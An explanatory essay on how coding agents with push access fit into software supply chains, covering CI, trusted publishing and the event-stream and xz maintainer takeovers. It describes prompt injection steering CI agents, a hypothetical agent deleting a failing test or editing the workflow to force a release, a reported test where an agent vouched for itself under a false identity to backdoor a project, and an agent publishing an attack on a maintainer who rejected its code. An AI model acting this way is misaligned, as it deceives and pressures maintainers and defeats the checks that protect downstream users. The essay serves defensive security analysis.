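# Coding agents with push access and the security of the software supply chain

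## From a commit to a published package

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it reaches the person who runs it: the code its developers wrote, the code they borrowed, the tools that assembled both, and the services that delivered the result. Most of the code is usually borrowed. Developers take small libraries from public collections, and those libraries draw on other libraries, so a change to one popular library can reach many machines whose owners have never heard of it. An attacker who alters such a library doesn't need to break into those machines, because their update routines will fetch the altered code.

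Coding agents now take part in this chain. They are AI models that read code, edit files and run tools over many steps with little supervision. Some agents only propose changes for a person to accept. Others have push access, which is permission to write changes directly into a project. If the project publishes automatically, one of those changes can trigger the release of a new version. How much an agent can affect depends on details of the publishing process that people outside software rarely see.

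### One bug fix, from report to installation

Take quaydate, an invented Python library that extracts dates from ordinary text. Its setup is a common one. Its maintainer, Ines, keeps it on the code-hosting site GitHub in a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of every change to them. Ines's account has administrative rights over the repository, and two friends have write access. Everyone else can read the code and open an issue, a public note that reports a fault or asks for a feature.

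Somebody opens an issue because quaydate misreads the 29th of February. Tomas, who has no write access, decides to fix it. He makes his own copy of the repository, starts a branch (a parallel line of work that leaves the main version unchanged), edits one file and saves the edit as a commit, which is a unit of change with an author, a date and a message. So far he has authority over only his own copy. He then opens a pull request, which is a request for Ines to take his commit into her main branch.

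The pull request starts automated jobs. Using such jobs to build, test or publish software whenever something happens in a repository is called continuous integration, or CI. GitHub describes a workflow in its CI service as a file in the repository that defines one or more jobs and the events that start them, such as a pushed commit, a pull request, a new issue or a set time of day. Each job runs on a server called a runner. Quaydate's test workflow tries Tomas's fix on a few hundred sample dates. At this step, the job holds the authority. GitHub gives it a temporary token for acting on the repository, and it may also read stored secrets, which are the passwords and keys that maintainers save in the repository's settings. Because Tomas is an outsider working from a copy, GitHub ordinarily withholds those secrets from the run he started.

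After the tests pass, Ines reads the change and merges it. GitHub checks that her account has write access, but it can't check how carefully she read. Unlike some projects, quaydate doesn't require a second person's approval before a merge.

Nobody can install the fix yet. To publish it, Ines creates a tag, a label (here 2.4.1) attached to one commit. Anyone with write access can create a tag unless the project restricts this. Quaydate has a second workflow that starts whenever someone creates a tag that looks like a version number. Its job builds the package, an archive in the format installers expect, and uploads it to a registry, a public service that distributes packages. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

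The registry checks a credential to decide whether to accept the upload. In the older method, the job reads a long-lived upload key from the stored secrets. In the newer one, trusted publishing, Ines has configured PyPI once to accept releases from this workflow, and the job exchanges a short-lived identity token from GitHub for temporary permission to upload. PyPI (2025) counted about 45,000 projects that had set this up by November of that year. With either method, nobody logs in at the moment of release. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns maintainers that trusted publishing, like any other login, does not guarantee that the code is safe or that the people who wrote it are trustworthy.

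The last step, installation, happens on someone else's computer. Quaydate is an indirect dependency of a hotel booking site, meaning that the site uses a calendar component that needs quaydate to run. A version rule that someone wrote into a file, perhaps years ago, allows the component to use any 2.4 version. The next time the booking company's CI job rebuilds the site, the installer therefore fetches 2.4.1. Nobody at the company has seen Tomas's commit, and possibly nobody there knows that quaydate exists.

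### The power to start the job

When publishing is automatic, whoever can start the publishing job can publish a release. Ines published version 2.4.1 without typing a password, by creating a tag that started the workflow. Any other person or program able to create that tag could have published a release too, and PyPI would have accepted it just as it accepted hers.

PyPI gives maintainers the same warning, telling them to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens", which are upload keys. It reasons that maintainers who would not give a person or piece of code the key should not let that person or code start the publishing workflow either. PyPI also points out that, by default, anyone who can commit to a repository without conditions can edit the publishing workflow, including the list of events that start it. In a project arranged like quaydate, permission to edit date-handling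 code is therefore also permission to ship software to everyone downstream.

This is a default, and maintainers can change it. They can limit who may create release tags, and they can add an approval gate, which stops the release until a named person approves it. Ines has done neither. Going back to a stored upload key would not help her, because the same tag would start the same job, which would then read the key, and a stored key could also be stolen.

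### Giving the agent a place to work

Suppose Tomas loses interest and Ines brings in a coding agent. What the agent can do to quaydate's users depends heavily on where she runs it and whose credentials it uses.

Ines might run the agent on her laptop, in a terminal or inside her code editor. The agent then edits files on her disk and pushes commits with her login, so GitHub treats the pushes as hers. In principle it can write to anything her account can, including the main branch, the tags, the workflow files and every other repository she has rights over. If she has saved an upload key for PyPI on the machine, the agent may be able to read that too. It can also trigger anything she can, including quaydate's publishing job. The only remaining restraints are the agent software's own permission settings and Ines's attention. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* illustrates how much an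 ordinary session can involve. It describes a quick CI setup for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which requires a developer with administrative rights who has already logged in to GitHub from the command line. The setup saves a credential among the repository's secrets, pushes a branch containing new workflow files, and opens a browser page so that the developer can create the pull request herself. Stopping there is sensible, but it is the tool designers' choice, since the developer's login would have allowed the tool to do more.

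A hosted agent, by contrast, runs on the vendor's infrastructure under its own account, so GitHub can tell it apart from Ines and apply separate rules to it. The clearest case is GitHub's own product, Copilot cloud agent. Ines can assign it an issue, or have it start by itself on a schedule or when somebody opens an issue. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task is limited to one repository, one branch, one pull request and 59 minutes. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent can push only to branches set aside for it, and that the person who requested the work can't approve it. Under these limits, the agent cannot create quaydate's release tag, and its code reaches the main branch only if a person merges it.

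Pushing a commit normally starts the test workflow, which runs the project's code with whatever tokens and secrets the project has given that job. GitHub therefore makes workflows wait for human approval before they run on the hosted agent's code. The wait is irritating because the agent can't learn whether its fix passed. In March 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could turn off the approval requirement, and warned of the risk in doing so (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Approval is still the default. A strict rule about who may author commits can also block Copilot entirely, so GitHub lets administrators exempt the agent from the rule. These options are convenient, but they widen the agent's originally narrow permissions.

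The remaining option is to run the agent inside a CI job. Ines adds a workflow file that calls the agent, and events in the repository then start it on a runner. With the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's integration for this purpose, the usual trigger is a comment that mentions the agent by name. The agent reads the discussion and the code, makes changes and pushes commits. A maintainer can also supply a standing instruction that runs on any event, such as a new pull request, without anyone mentioning the agent. Before the agent starts, the integration checks that whoever triggered it has write access and is human, though maintainers can exempt particular users and bots from these checks. Under the default rules, a stranger's issue therefore shouldn't start Ines's agent, but the agent will still read the stranger's text when she asks it to deal with the issue.

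Anthropic says the integration relies on three permissions, which let the agent read and write files, issues and pull requests. The app that maintainers install to provide them requests considerably more access because other Anthropic products share it. The full set includes write access to workflow files and the ability to re-run workflows, and GitHub does not let anyone accept only part of it. A project that wants to grant only the three permissions has to create its own app. Anthropic further limits how the agent can use these permissions, so the list overstates what the model can do on a given run, but it is still a fair measure of the access the project has granted. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a security study of such agents from four vendors, describes a typical one as holding a token for the repository, running commands on the runner and posting public comments.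 In some configurations, it can also start other workflows. Whether it could start quaydate's publishing job would depend on how Ines had set things up, and she may never have considered this.

### How common this is

Published figures for agent use differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The largest comes from GitHub's yearly report on its platform, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. These pull requests numbered 110 million in September, roughly six times the March figure. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher, and that the count doesn't show how many lines of the final code an agent wrote. The report's activity totals also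 generally include private repositories, as EconoTimes notes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and much private work is never published to a public registry.

*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) is the better guide to the packages that other software relies on. It examines 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen registries and counts commits that carry an explicit AI marker, either an agent's name as author or a line crediting an AI tool. These made up 0.48 percent of commits in August 2025 and 5.32 percent in July 2026. The method misses undeclared use, so 5.32 percent is a minimum. Ten repositories supplied 40.8 percent of the year's marked commits, while about four in five active repositories had none. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which draws on a far larger archive of code, reports a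 comparable level in the projects it followed. Excluding ordinary bots, the share was 1.6 percent of commits in December 2025 and 6.7 percent by March 2026.

In the critical packages, nearly all the growth in marked commits came from those that credit a tool as an assistant, which rose from 0.08 to 4.92 percent over the year. Commits that an agent made under its own name rose temporarily but ended the year at 0.41 percent, close to the 0.40 percent where they began. A CI job can leave the same kind of credit as an assistant, so the marker doesn't show where the agent was running. Most of the commits crediting an assistant probably came from developers using agents on their own machines with their own logins. If so, the fastest-growing form of agent access in these packages is the one GitHub is least able to distinguish from a person.

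The available figures for agents inside CI jobs are counts of workflow files. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 that refer to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these files may be unused, and one repository can hold several, so these aren't counts of projects. They still indicate that thousands of public repositories have agents of this kind.

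### Where the harm can come from

If a bad version of quaydate one day reaches the booking site and an agent had a hand in it, at least three quite different stories could lie behind the release. (A plain mistake would be a fourth, but Tomas could have made that.)

An outsider may have steered the agent. Agents read issues, comments and files that strangers wrote, and a stranger can plant text there that the model follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The attacker never has access to quaydate, but influences the agent, which does. Isbarov and colleagues found at least one high-severity attack that worked against every vendor's agent they tested, in fully automated setups where no maintainer approved the run beforehand.

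Somebody may instead have taken the agent's access and used it directly, in which case the model's behaviour hardly matters. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a criminal group that Google's threat analysts track as UNC6780. The group stole tokens from CI runners and used them to publish compromised versions of packages, which then passed automated trust checks. It also collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. A token on a runner is worth stealing even without an agent present, but every agent that a project adds to its CI adds another job that holds credentials.

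The third possibility is that nobody interfered and the agent chose a harmful route itself. Ines asks it to get the release out by Friday, but a test keeps failing. Although nobody told the agent to ship broken code, it removes the test, or edits the workflow so that the job no longer waits for the result, and then creates the tag. In a more troubling version, the agent would plant something harmful on purpose, to pursue an aim its user never gave it.

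The distinction matters because a control that works in one case may be useless in another. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent helps a lot against steering but does nothing about an agent that goes wrong unprompted. Credentials that expire in minutes limit a thief, but a steered agent can do its damage while they are still valid. The cases can also overlap. Some of the attacks in *GitInject* got the agent to give up a credential, which the attacker could then use without the agent. All three cases may be indistinguishable at the registry, which receives a correctly authorised upload of quaydate 2.4.2 each time.

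## Attackers who became maintainers in event-stream and xz

Before agents could push code, people had shown that a correctly authorised release can be an attack. The JavaScript library event-stream in 2018 and the compression library xz in 2024 both shipped harmful code after a maintainer gave a helpful stranger the right to publish, so neither attacker had to steal a password.

### event-stream, 2018

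event-stream helps programs handle data that arrives in pieces. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages on npm and had not released a new version of this one for about two years, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). Even so, 3,931 other packages depended on it, and *The anatomy of the event-stream attack* puts its downloads at about two million a week.

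When a user called right9ctrl offered to help with event-stream, Tarr gave them write access on GitHub and full publishing rights on npm. Writing as dominictarr (2018) in *statement on event-stream compromise*, he explained that he had made the library for fun, had long since moved on, and got "literally nothing" from maintaining it. He recalled a restaurant promoting him from dishwasher to cook, with far more responsibility for only fifty cents more an hour, and said that maintaining a popular package doesn't bring even that small a raise. Sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common since npm's early days, and Tarr thought right9ctrl "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

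The attack took about two months, by Snyk's timeline. On 5 August 2018 a user going by Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream. In early September right9ctrl made innocuous changes to event-stream, and on 9 September released version 3.3.6, which added the still harmless flatmap-stream as a dependency. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0, so people who looked at the current code would have found nothing odd, while projects on the older version kept the dependency. On 5 October a harmful version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.1, appeared on npm. Nobody had changed event-stream that day, but new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 began to fetch the harmful version because of a flexible version rule. The hotel booking site got quaydate 2.4.1 through the same kind of rule.

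The hidden code targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and did nothing on most machines. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the code became part of the app when Copay's developers built a release. On customers' devices, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay at first believed that no public release contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

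This narrow targeting kept the attack quiet. Users discovered it because the harmful code used an outdated function, which made nodemon, a popular development tool, print a warning. A developer, Jayden Seric, reported the unexplained warning on 29 October. Three weeks later, another user, FallingSnow, suspected an attack and raised it with the event-stream project. npm says it was notified on the morning of 26 November, and it removed both packages that day, 52 days after the harmful version was published. Tarr couldn't have withdrawn the release himself, because he no longer had publishing rights to his own package.

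Snyk counted 8 million downloads in that time, and CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives a rough estimate of over 12 million. Most of those downloads harmed nobody. Snyk thinks the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

### xz, 2021 to 2024

xz is part of most Linux systems. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and he was still looking after the project, unpaid, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first small patch to its mailing list on 29 October 2021. The dates here come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. Collin merged one for the first time in February 2022.

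In April someone named Jigar Kumar joined the list to complain that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May someone named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. A week later Kumar complained again about the unmerged patches, and in June he said there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest but that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care, and he reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it but added that "the community desires more".

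*A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (2024), which goes through this exchange message by message, points out that the people making demands never offered to do any of the work and that only Jia Tan did. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data, and the timeline concludes that somebody created them to push Collin into sharing control. The pressure gradually worked, and by 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan was merging changes directly. Tan published version 5.4.2 on 18 March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval. Tan also took over less visible duties. From March 2023, a Google service that automatically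 tests open-source code sent its bug reports to Tan, and in January 2024 the project's website moved to hosting that Tan controlled.

Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, released on 24 February and 9 March 2024, contained a backdoor. It targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. On Debian, Fedora and several related systems, the OpenSSH server loads xz's library indirectly. With the altered library, the attacker could run any command on such a machine without logging in.

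The trigger for the xz backdoor was only ever in the release archives, so reading the repository would not have revealed how the backdoor started. The repository did contain harmful files, but they were inert without the trigger. Linux distributions often build software from a release archive, which a maintainer prepares and signs. These archives normally include some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file wasn't suspicious. Collin confirmed in a statement that Jia Tan had created and signed both xz archives. Build provenance, the signed record of how a package was built, might have exposed the mismatch between the archives and the repository, but it could not have shown a maintainer's intentions.

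Jia Tan now needed distributions to adopt the new version quickly. On 29 February a developer had proposed an unrelated cleanup of another Linux component that would have cut the link between xz and OpenSSH. According to the timeline, one researcher guessed that this hurried the attacker. Tan wrote to a Fedora developer and filed a request with Ubuntu. Someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had sent xz two patches in 2023 and left no other apparent trace, asked Debian to update, and messages from more unknown addresses supported the request.

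Andres Freund stopped the xz attack by disclosing it on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) recounted noticing over several weeks that logins on a Debian test system used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the fault to xz itself. He wrote that he was not a security researcher. Version 5.6.0 had been out for 34 days and had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux distributions, including Fedora's beta and Debian's testing branch, so far fewer machines were exposed than would have been a few months later.

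### Valid credentials and real work

The owners had deliberately given the people who published these releases the rights to do so. npm and GitHub therefore had no reason to refuse the releases, and stricter login rules would not have stopped them.

The attackers also did useful work. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Jia Tan's contributions are still in the xz source code. Collin considered purging the malicious files from the project's history, which would have meant dropping eight commits. A reviewer judging Jia Tan's patches one at a time in 2022 would have been right to accept them, which suggests that better review of individual commits may not be enough to prevent such attacks.

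By the end, there was also hardly anyone reviewing the code. Tarr had left, and Collin was exhausted and glad of the help. Both attacks were discovered because someone was curious about a symptom that most people would have ignored, and both symptoms came from flaws in the attackers' own code. An attack without such a flaw might never have been recorded, so the discovery of these two is only limited reassurance, and we can't estimate from them how many others there are.

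The attacker right9ctrl added the dependency to event-stream five days after making a first visible commit, whereas Jia Tan worked on xz for 28 months before releasing the backdoor. The difference probably had more to do with the owners than with the attackers' skill. Tarr wanted to be rid of his package, while Collin still cared about his, and read and sometimes reworked the contributions he received. The main protection for a project like xz was therefore that an impostor had to do a maintainer's job for years.

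### Which of those costs agents lower

That protection came from the attack's need for skilled labour, patience and false identities that remained convincing. Building the backdoor also took expertise. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) calls it "incredibly complex".

Producing acceptable patches now takes much less work. As late as September 2025, chris_se (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, argued in *"AI" alarmism* that language models were very far from being able to pull off an attack like the one on xz, and agreed with another reader who doubted they could write even one solid commit, let alone months of them. The doubt about commits is now out of date, since commits with declared AI assistance alone made up about one in twenty commits in critical packages by July 2026.

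An agent had begun building its own record of contributions well before that. In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who works for the security company Socket and maintains a JavaScript database called PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent looking for high-impact projects to contribute to. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent had landed 23 commits across 22 projects. The code was harmless and had passed human review. Socket called the behaviour reputation farming and warned that it could be preparation for later attacks. The agent may simply have been advertising, since it also offered paid help with OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and a list of merged contributions could attract customers. Lawson knew he was dealing with an agent only because it told him in the email.

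One commit per project is still far from the standing Jia Tan had, which came from staying with a single project, answering its mail and taking on its chores. The Kai Gritun case shows that the first steps take little effort, but not that an agent can earn that kind of trust. An agent also can't make a cautious maintainer grant access any sooner, but it can reduce the human attention needed in the meantime. Whoever was behind Jia Tan had to spend 28 months of human attention on one target, much of it on routine work that agents now do. This is an inference from the labor involved, and nobody has documented such a campaign run with agents.

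Creating false identities was perhaps always the easy part of the xz attack, since Kumar and Ens sent only a handful of emails between them. Staying consistent for years was harder, and Jia Tan occasionally slipped, using a stray email address in one commit and a different full name in another. Agents have since produced both of the supporting roles that the attack needed, a second identity and a bully. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which an agent used a false identity to vouch for itself.

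An agent has also bullied a maintainer outside a test. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month, rejected a change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article attacking his character. His account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The article was much cruder than the messages to Collin. It was also public, so other people could defend the maintainer, whereas Collin had faced his critics on a quiet mailing list.

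An attacker can also take over a trusted account instead of earning trust. In June 2026 Fedora's quality team noticed that an established contributor's account was reassigning and closing bug reports erratically, apparently through an AI agent. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* adds that developers reverted related patches to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The account's owner denied running the agent and blamed stolen credentials, according to Lemon Blog's *Suspected AI Agent Activity in Fedora Raises New Software Supply Chain Concerns*. LinuxSecurity found no evidence of malware or a backdoor, so this may not have been an attack. Still, if the owner is right, someone ran an agent under a name that other developers already trusted. Two-factor login would make that harder. After xz, Fedora's developers discussed making it mandatory but only recommended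 it to their most privileged packagers, It's FOSS reports.

### Whether suspicion makes up for it

Maintainers have changed as well, and would be more suspicious today of a stranger with helpful patches and a few impatient supporters than they were of Jia Tan. After xz, the Linux Foundation published an alert listing signs of a takeover attempt, including unknown people asking to become maintainers and other unknown people endorsing them. At an industry meeting in March 2025, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), one participant said they treated every commit as possibly malicious, and others agreed.

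AI-written contributions have since pushed the whole open source culture in that direction. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) describes how Rust, Godot and curl have also tightened their rules. For any new code, matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of the change. GitHub now lets projects limit pull requests and issues to existing collaborators. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites a public list of 221 large or important projects with AI policies, 24 of which ban AI-generated contributions outright. Jazzband, an open-membership group that jointly maintained Python packages, shut down and cited safety as one reason. The custom Tarr followed in 2018 has clearly weakened, and an attack as quick as right9ctrl's is probably harder now.

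In June 2026 GitHub let projects cap the number of pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and in October it added automatic exemptions for accounts above a certain age or with enough merged work. Chiang argues that these limits address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust, because serious attacks tend to come through people whom a project already trusts. The xz attack supports this argument. The exemptions are a sensible way to spare regular contributors, but they would also have covered the xz attacker, Jia Tan, who by 2023 had both an old enough account and enough merged work.

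*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) proposes richer signals: small tests of real engagement before a maintainer spends time on a contribution, and reputations that carry over from one project to another. It also concedes that if AI tools judge the engagement, contributors can fake it as easily as they now produce the code. An attacker eagerly collecting merged patches would now also look much like someone building a CV. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that a substantial share of the contributions he receives come from people who use AI to impress recruiters.

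Suspicion also takes time, which maintainers lack. Chiang quotes GitHub as saying that "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." More than 15 percent of the reports sent to curl's bug bounty used to describe real vulnerabilities. From 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, and the project closed the programme in January 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found volunteers elsewhere struggling with the same problem, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning that many of the affected projects have no reliable funding. Companies that send people to security summits may be able to treat every commit as hostile. A lone maintainer can do so only for a while before becoming as tired as Tarr and Collin were when they welcomed offers of competent help.

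The remaining option is to check contributors' identities. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting in July 2025 stressed the importance of knowing who develops the software they use. Requiring contributors to prove they are real people would hinder anyone running dozens of artificial contributors. But it would not have kept out right9ctrl, who was presumably a real person, and it can't establish who is using an account after the check.

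## Trusted publishing and releases without stored credentials

Registries check a credential and don't try to judge contributors. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 so that automated releases would no longer need a stored upload key.

### Keys that leak

A stored key works for anyone who has it, from any computer. npm warns in its documentation that such keys can end up in job logs or configuration files, often carry wider permissions than the job needs, and remain usable until somebody revokes them. Tobias Bieniek, who built the newer design for crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, recalls in *Trusted Publishing* that the keys Rust developers stored often had no expiry date. In 2026 somebody used a stolen key of this kind to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent.

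Stolen credentials also let an attack spread from one project to others. GitHub (2026) describes a year of attacks in which malware got into one project, collected any credentials it found there, and used them to publish infected versions of other people's packages. Its first recommendation to maintainers is to remove long-lived credentials from CI.

PyPI launched trusted publishing on 20 April 2023, at first only for projects on GitHub. According to PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023), Google paid for the work and the security firm Trail of Bits did much of it. RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, had followed by May 2024, when GoRails' *Rubygems Trusted Publishing* (2024) explained how to use it. In *crates.io*, Bieniek (2025) announced Rust's version on 11 July 2025 and credited PyPI's team with the idea. npm, which GitHub owns, made its version generally available on 31 July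 2025.

Trusted publishing is now widely available. When npm added support for the CI service CircleCI in April 2026, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) said that a large majority of npm publishers used a supported CI provider. That share doesn't measure actual use, and in August InfoQ (2026) still called trusted publishing opt-in and unevenly adopted.

GitHub is meanwhile restricting the use of stored npm tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set out shorter token lifetimes and a date for revoking the oldest type. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with tokens that let automated jobs skip two-factor login.

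Setting up trusted publishing doesn't by itself disable the old keys. GitHub (2025) told maintainers in its launch announcement that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized", but npm's documentation says that keys and manual publishing continue to work alongside the workflow. A maintainer who relied on the announcement could have left a forgotten key active for months. npm recommends turning on a separate setting that refuses keys. In January 2026, crates.io added a "Trusted Publishing Only" mode, which lets a package's owners disable publishing with keys, so a leaked key can no longer be used to release the package (Bieniek, 2026, in *crates.io*).

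### How the exchange works

Ines, quaydate's maintainer, has to set this up once. She logs in to PyPI and enters the GitHub account that owns the repository, the repository's name and the filename of the publishing workflow. She can also name an environment, a set of rules on GitHub that a job can run under, but she leaves that blank. PyPI saves these entries as a trusted publisher for quaydate. GitHub advises maintainers to type them carefully, because naming the wrong repository or workflow is equivalent to sharing an upload key.

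The rest happens at each release:

1. Ines creates the tag 2.4.1, and the publishing workflow starts on a runner.
2. The publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub issues a short-lived statement describing the run and signs it with a private key that only GitHub holds.
3. The job sends the token to PyPI, which verifies the signature with GitHub's public key. As Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains, an attacker who knows everything written in a token still can't forge one.
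4. PyPI compares the token's fields with the trusted publishers that maintainers have registered.
5. If it finds a match, PyPI returns an upload credential that works for 15 minutes. The job uploads quaydate 2.4.1 with it.

The other registries follow the same pattern with small differences. Rustmax's copy of the crates.io design proposal, *Security Improvements for CI Publishing to crates.io*, describes a credential that would typically last less than an hour. On PyPI, the credential covers every project whose registered publisher matches. This is convenient for a team that releases several packages from one workflow, but a single bad run can affect all of them.

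Trusted publishing exchanges GitHub's temporary identity token for a temporary PyPI token. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* says that PyPI could have accepted GitHub's token directly, and gives several reasons for the extra step. One is that leaked PyPI tokens are easier to detect. They begin with a recognisable prefix, so GitHub can find them in public repositories and PyPI can revoke them automatically. An identity token looks like random characters and would be much harder to spot.

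The table shows a simplified, invented token for quaydate's release, with the checks that PyPI and npm document. GitHub puts many more fields into a real token, most of which neither registry needs.

| Field | Value for quaydate 2.4.1 | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | GitHub | Checks | Checks |
| Intended recipient | The registry | Checks | Checks |
| Expiry time | A few minutes away | Checks | Checks |
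| Repository name | ines-example/quaydate | Checks | Checks |
| Owner's permanent ID | 7305512 | Checks | Ignores until the first release |
| Repository's permanent ID | 418220967 | Ignores | Ignores until the first release |
| Workflow filename | publish.yml | Checks | Checks |
| Environment | None | Checks if registered | Checks if registered |
| Event that started the run | New tag | Warns maintainers about one type | Refuses two types |
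| Branch or tag | Tag 2.4.1 | Ignores | Ignores |
| Commit | 9f3c07… | Ignores | Ignores |
| Account that started the run | ines-example | Ignores | Ignores |

### Which workflow ran, and who started it

A matching token shows that a workflow file with the right name ran in the right repository, but not who wrote the code. The token has no field for authors, and although it identifies a commit, PyPI doesn't compare that commit with anything.

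GitHub supplies a field that identifies the account that initiated the workflow run. If Ines gave an agent its own account and let it create tags, the field would contain the agent's account, but PyPI would still accept the release. If the agent used Ines's login, the field would contain her name, so checking it would not reveal that an agent had started the run.

PyPI registers trusted publishers to projects rather than people, so a project can gain and lose maintainers without redoing its setup. But any trusted publisher a maintainer registered stays in place after that person is removed from the project. PyPI tells projects to review their trusted publishers whenever a maintainer leaves.

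Attackers have exploited both gaps. On 1 June 2026, someone who had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account published more than 30 malicious packages under the name of Red Hat's cloud services. According to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), npm accepted them because trusted publishing checks a workflow's filename but not its branch. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker did not need to change that branch to publish.

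In the second case, the attacker had no access to the project. On 28 August 2026, ten malicious versions of a JavaScript code generator with 671,000 downloads a month appeared on npm. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* found that the project's release workflow did not check who requested a release, so any GitHub user could start one. npm received a genuine token from the project's own workflow.

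Registries have since begun to check the field that records the type of event. In January 2026 crates.io stopped accepting tokens from runs started by two types of event, which Bieniek writes had caused several security incidents and were "not worth the risk". npm already had a similar restriction on one event type, and The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that in October npm extended it to runs started by a comment, the kind of trigger involved in the August attack. GitHub also planned to block the most notorious event type by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, according to a notice on its blog.

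These refusals are useful because they protect even projects whose maintainers have never thought about triggers. But they are aimed at strangers. A collaborator or an agent with push access can start a release by pushing an ordinary tag, and a registry that refused releases triggered by tags would also refuse most legitimate ones.

### Optional protections and who enforces them

Ines could narrow the set of people and programs able to release quaydate. PyPI recommends several measures, all of which she would set up on GitHub:

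- A tag rule limits who may create tags that look like version numbers. With one in place, a collaborator whose role the rule excludes could still push code but couldn't start the release this way.
- A named environment with required reviewers makes the publishing job wait until a person on a list approves it. Until then, the job can't request a token.
- A separate build job keeps the project's code, and all the tools needed to build it, out of the job that can request a token. The publishing job then only fetches the finished package and uploads it.

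A registry can enforce only a small part of this. If Ines registers an environment called "release", PyPI will reject any token that lacks that name, but it can't check what the environment restricts. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* makes this point about npm, where a maintainer has to set both the environment name on the registry and the actual restriction on GitHub. The GitHub restriction provides the protection. snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely*, by a Python core developer, notes that an environment can exist without restricting anything, and advises requiring an approval. A token from an environment with no rules looks the same to the registry as one from an environment with three reviewers, and the token doesn't include tag rules either.

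A registry could therefore require an environment's name, but to require a reviewer it would need more information from GitHub than the token now contains. None of the registries whose instructions are discussed here requires even the name. PyPI calls an environment "optional, but strongly recommended", npm also makes it optional, and RubyGems suggests one for projects where many people have access to the repository. Arrange Act Assert says that many npm maintainers leave the entry blank, which is plausible, but this is one developer's impression rather than a count.

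A package can also have several trusted publishers. PyPI has long allowed this, because some packages need separate builds for Linux, Windows and macOS. npm began allowing it in September 2026. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes the configurations as independent and additive, so a release needs to match only one. If Ines required a reviewer for her main publishing workflow but left an older workflow registered without one, the reviewer would add little protection.

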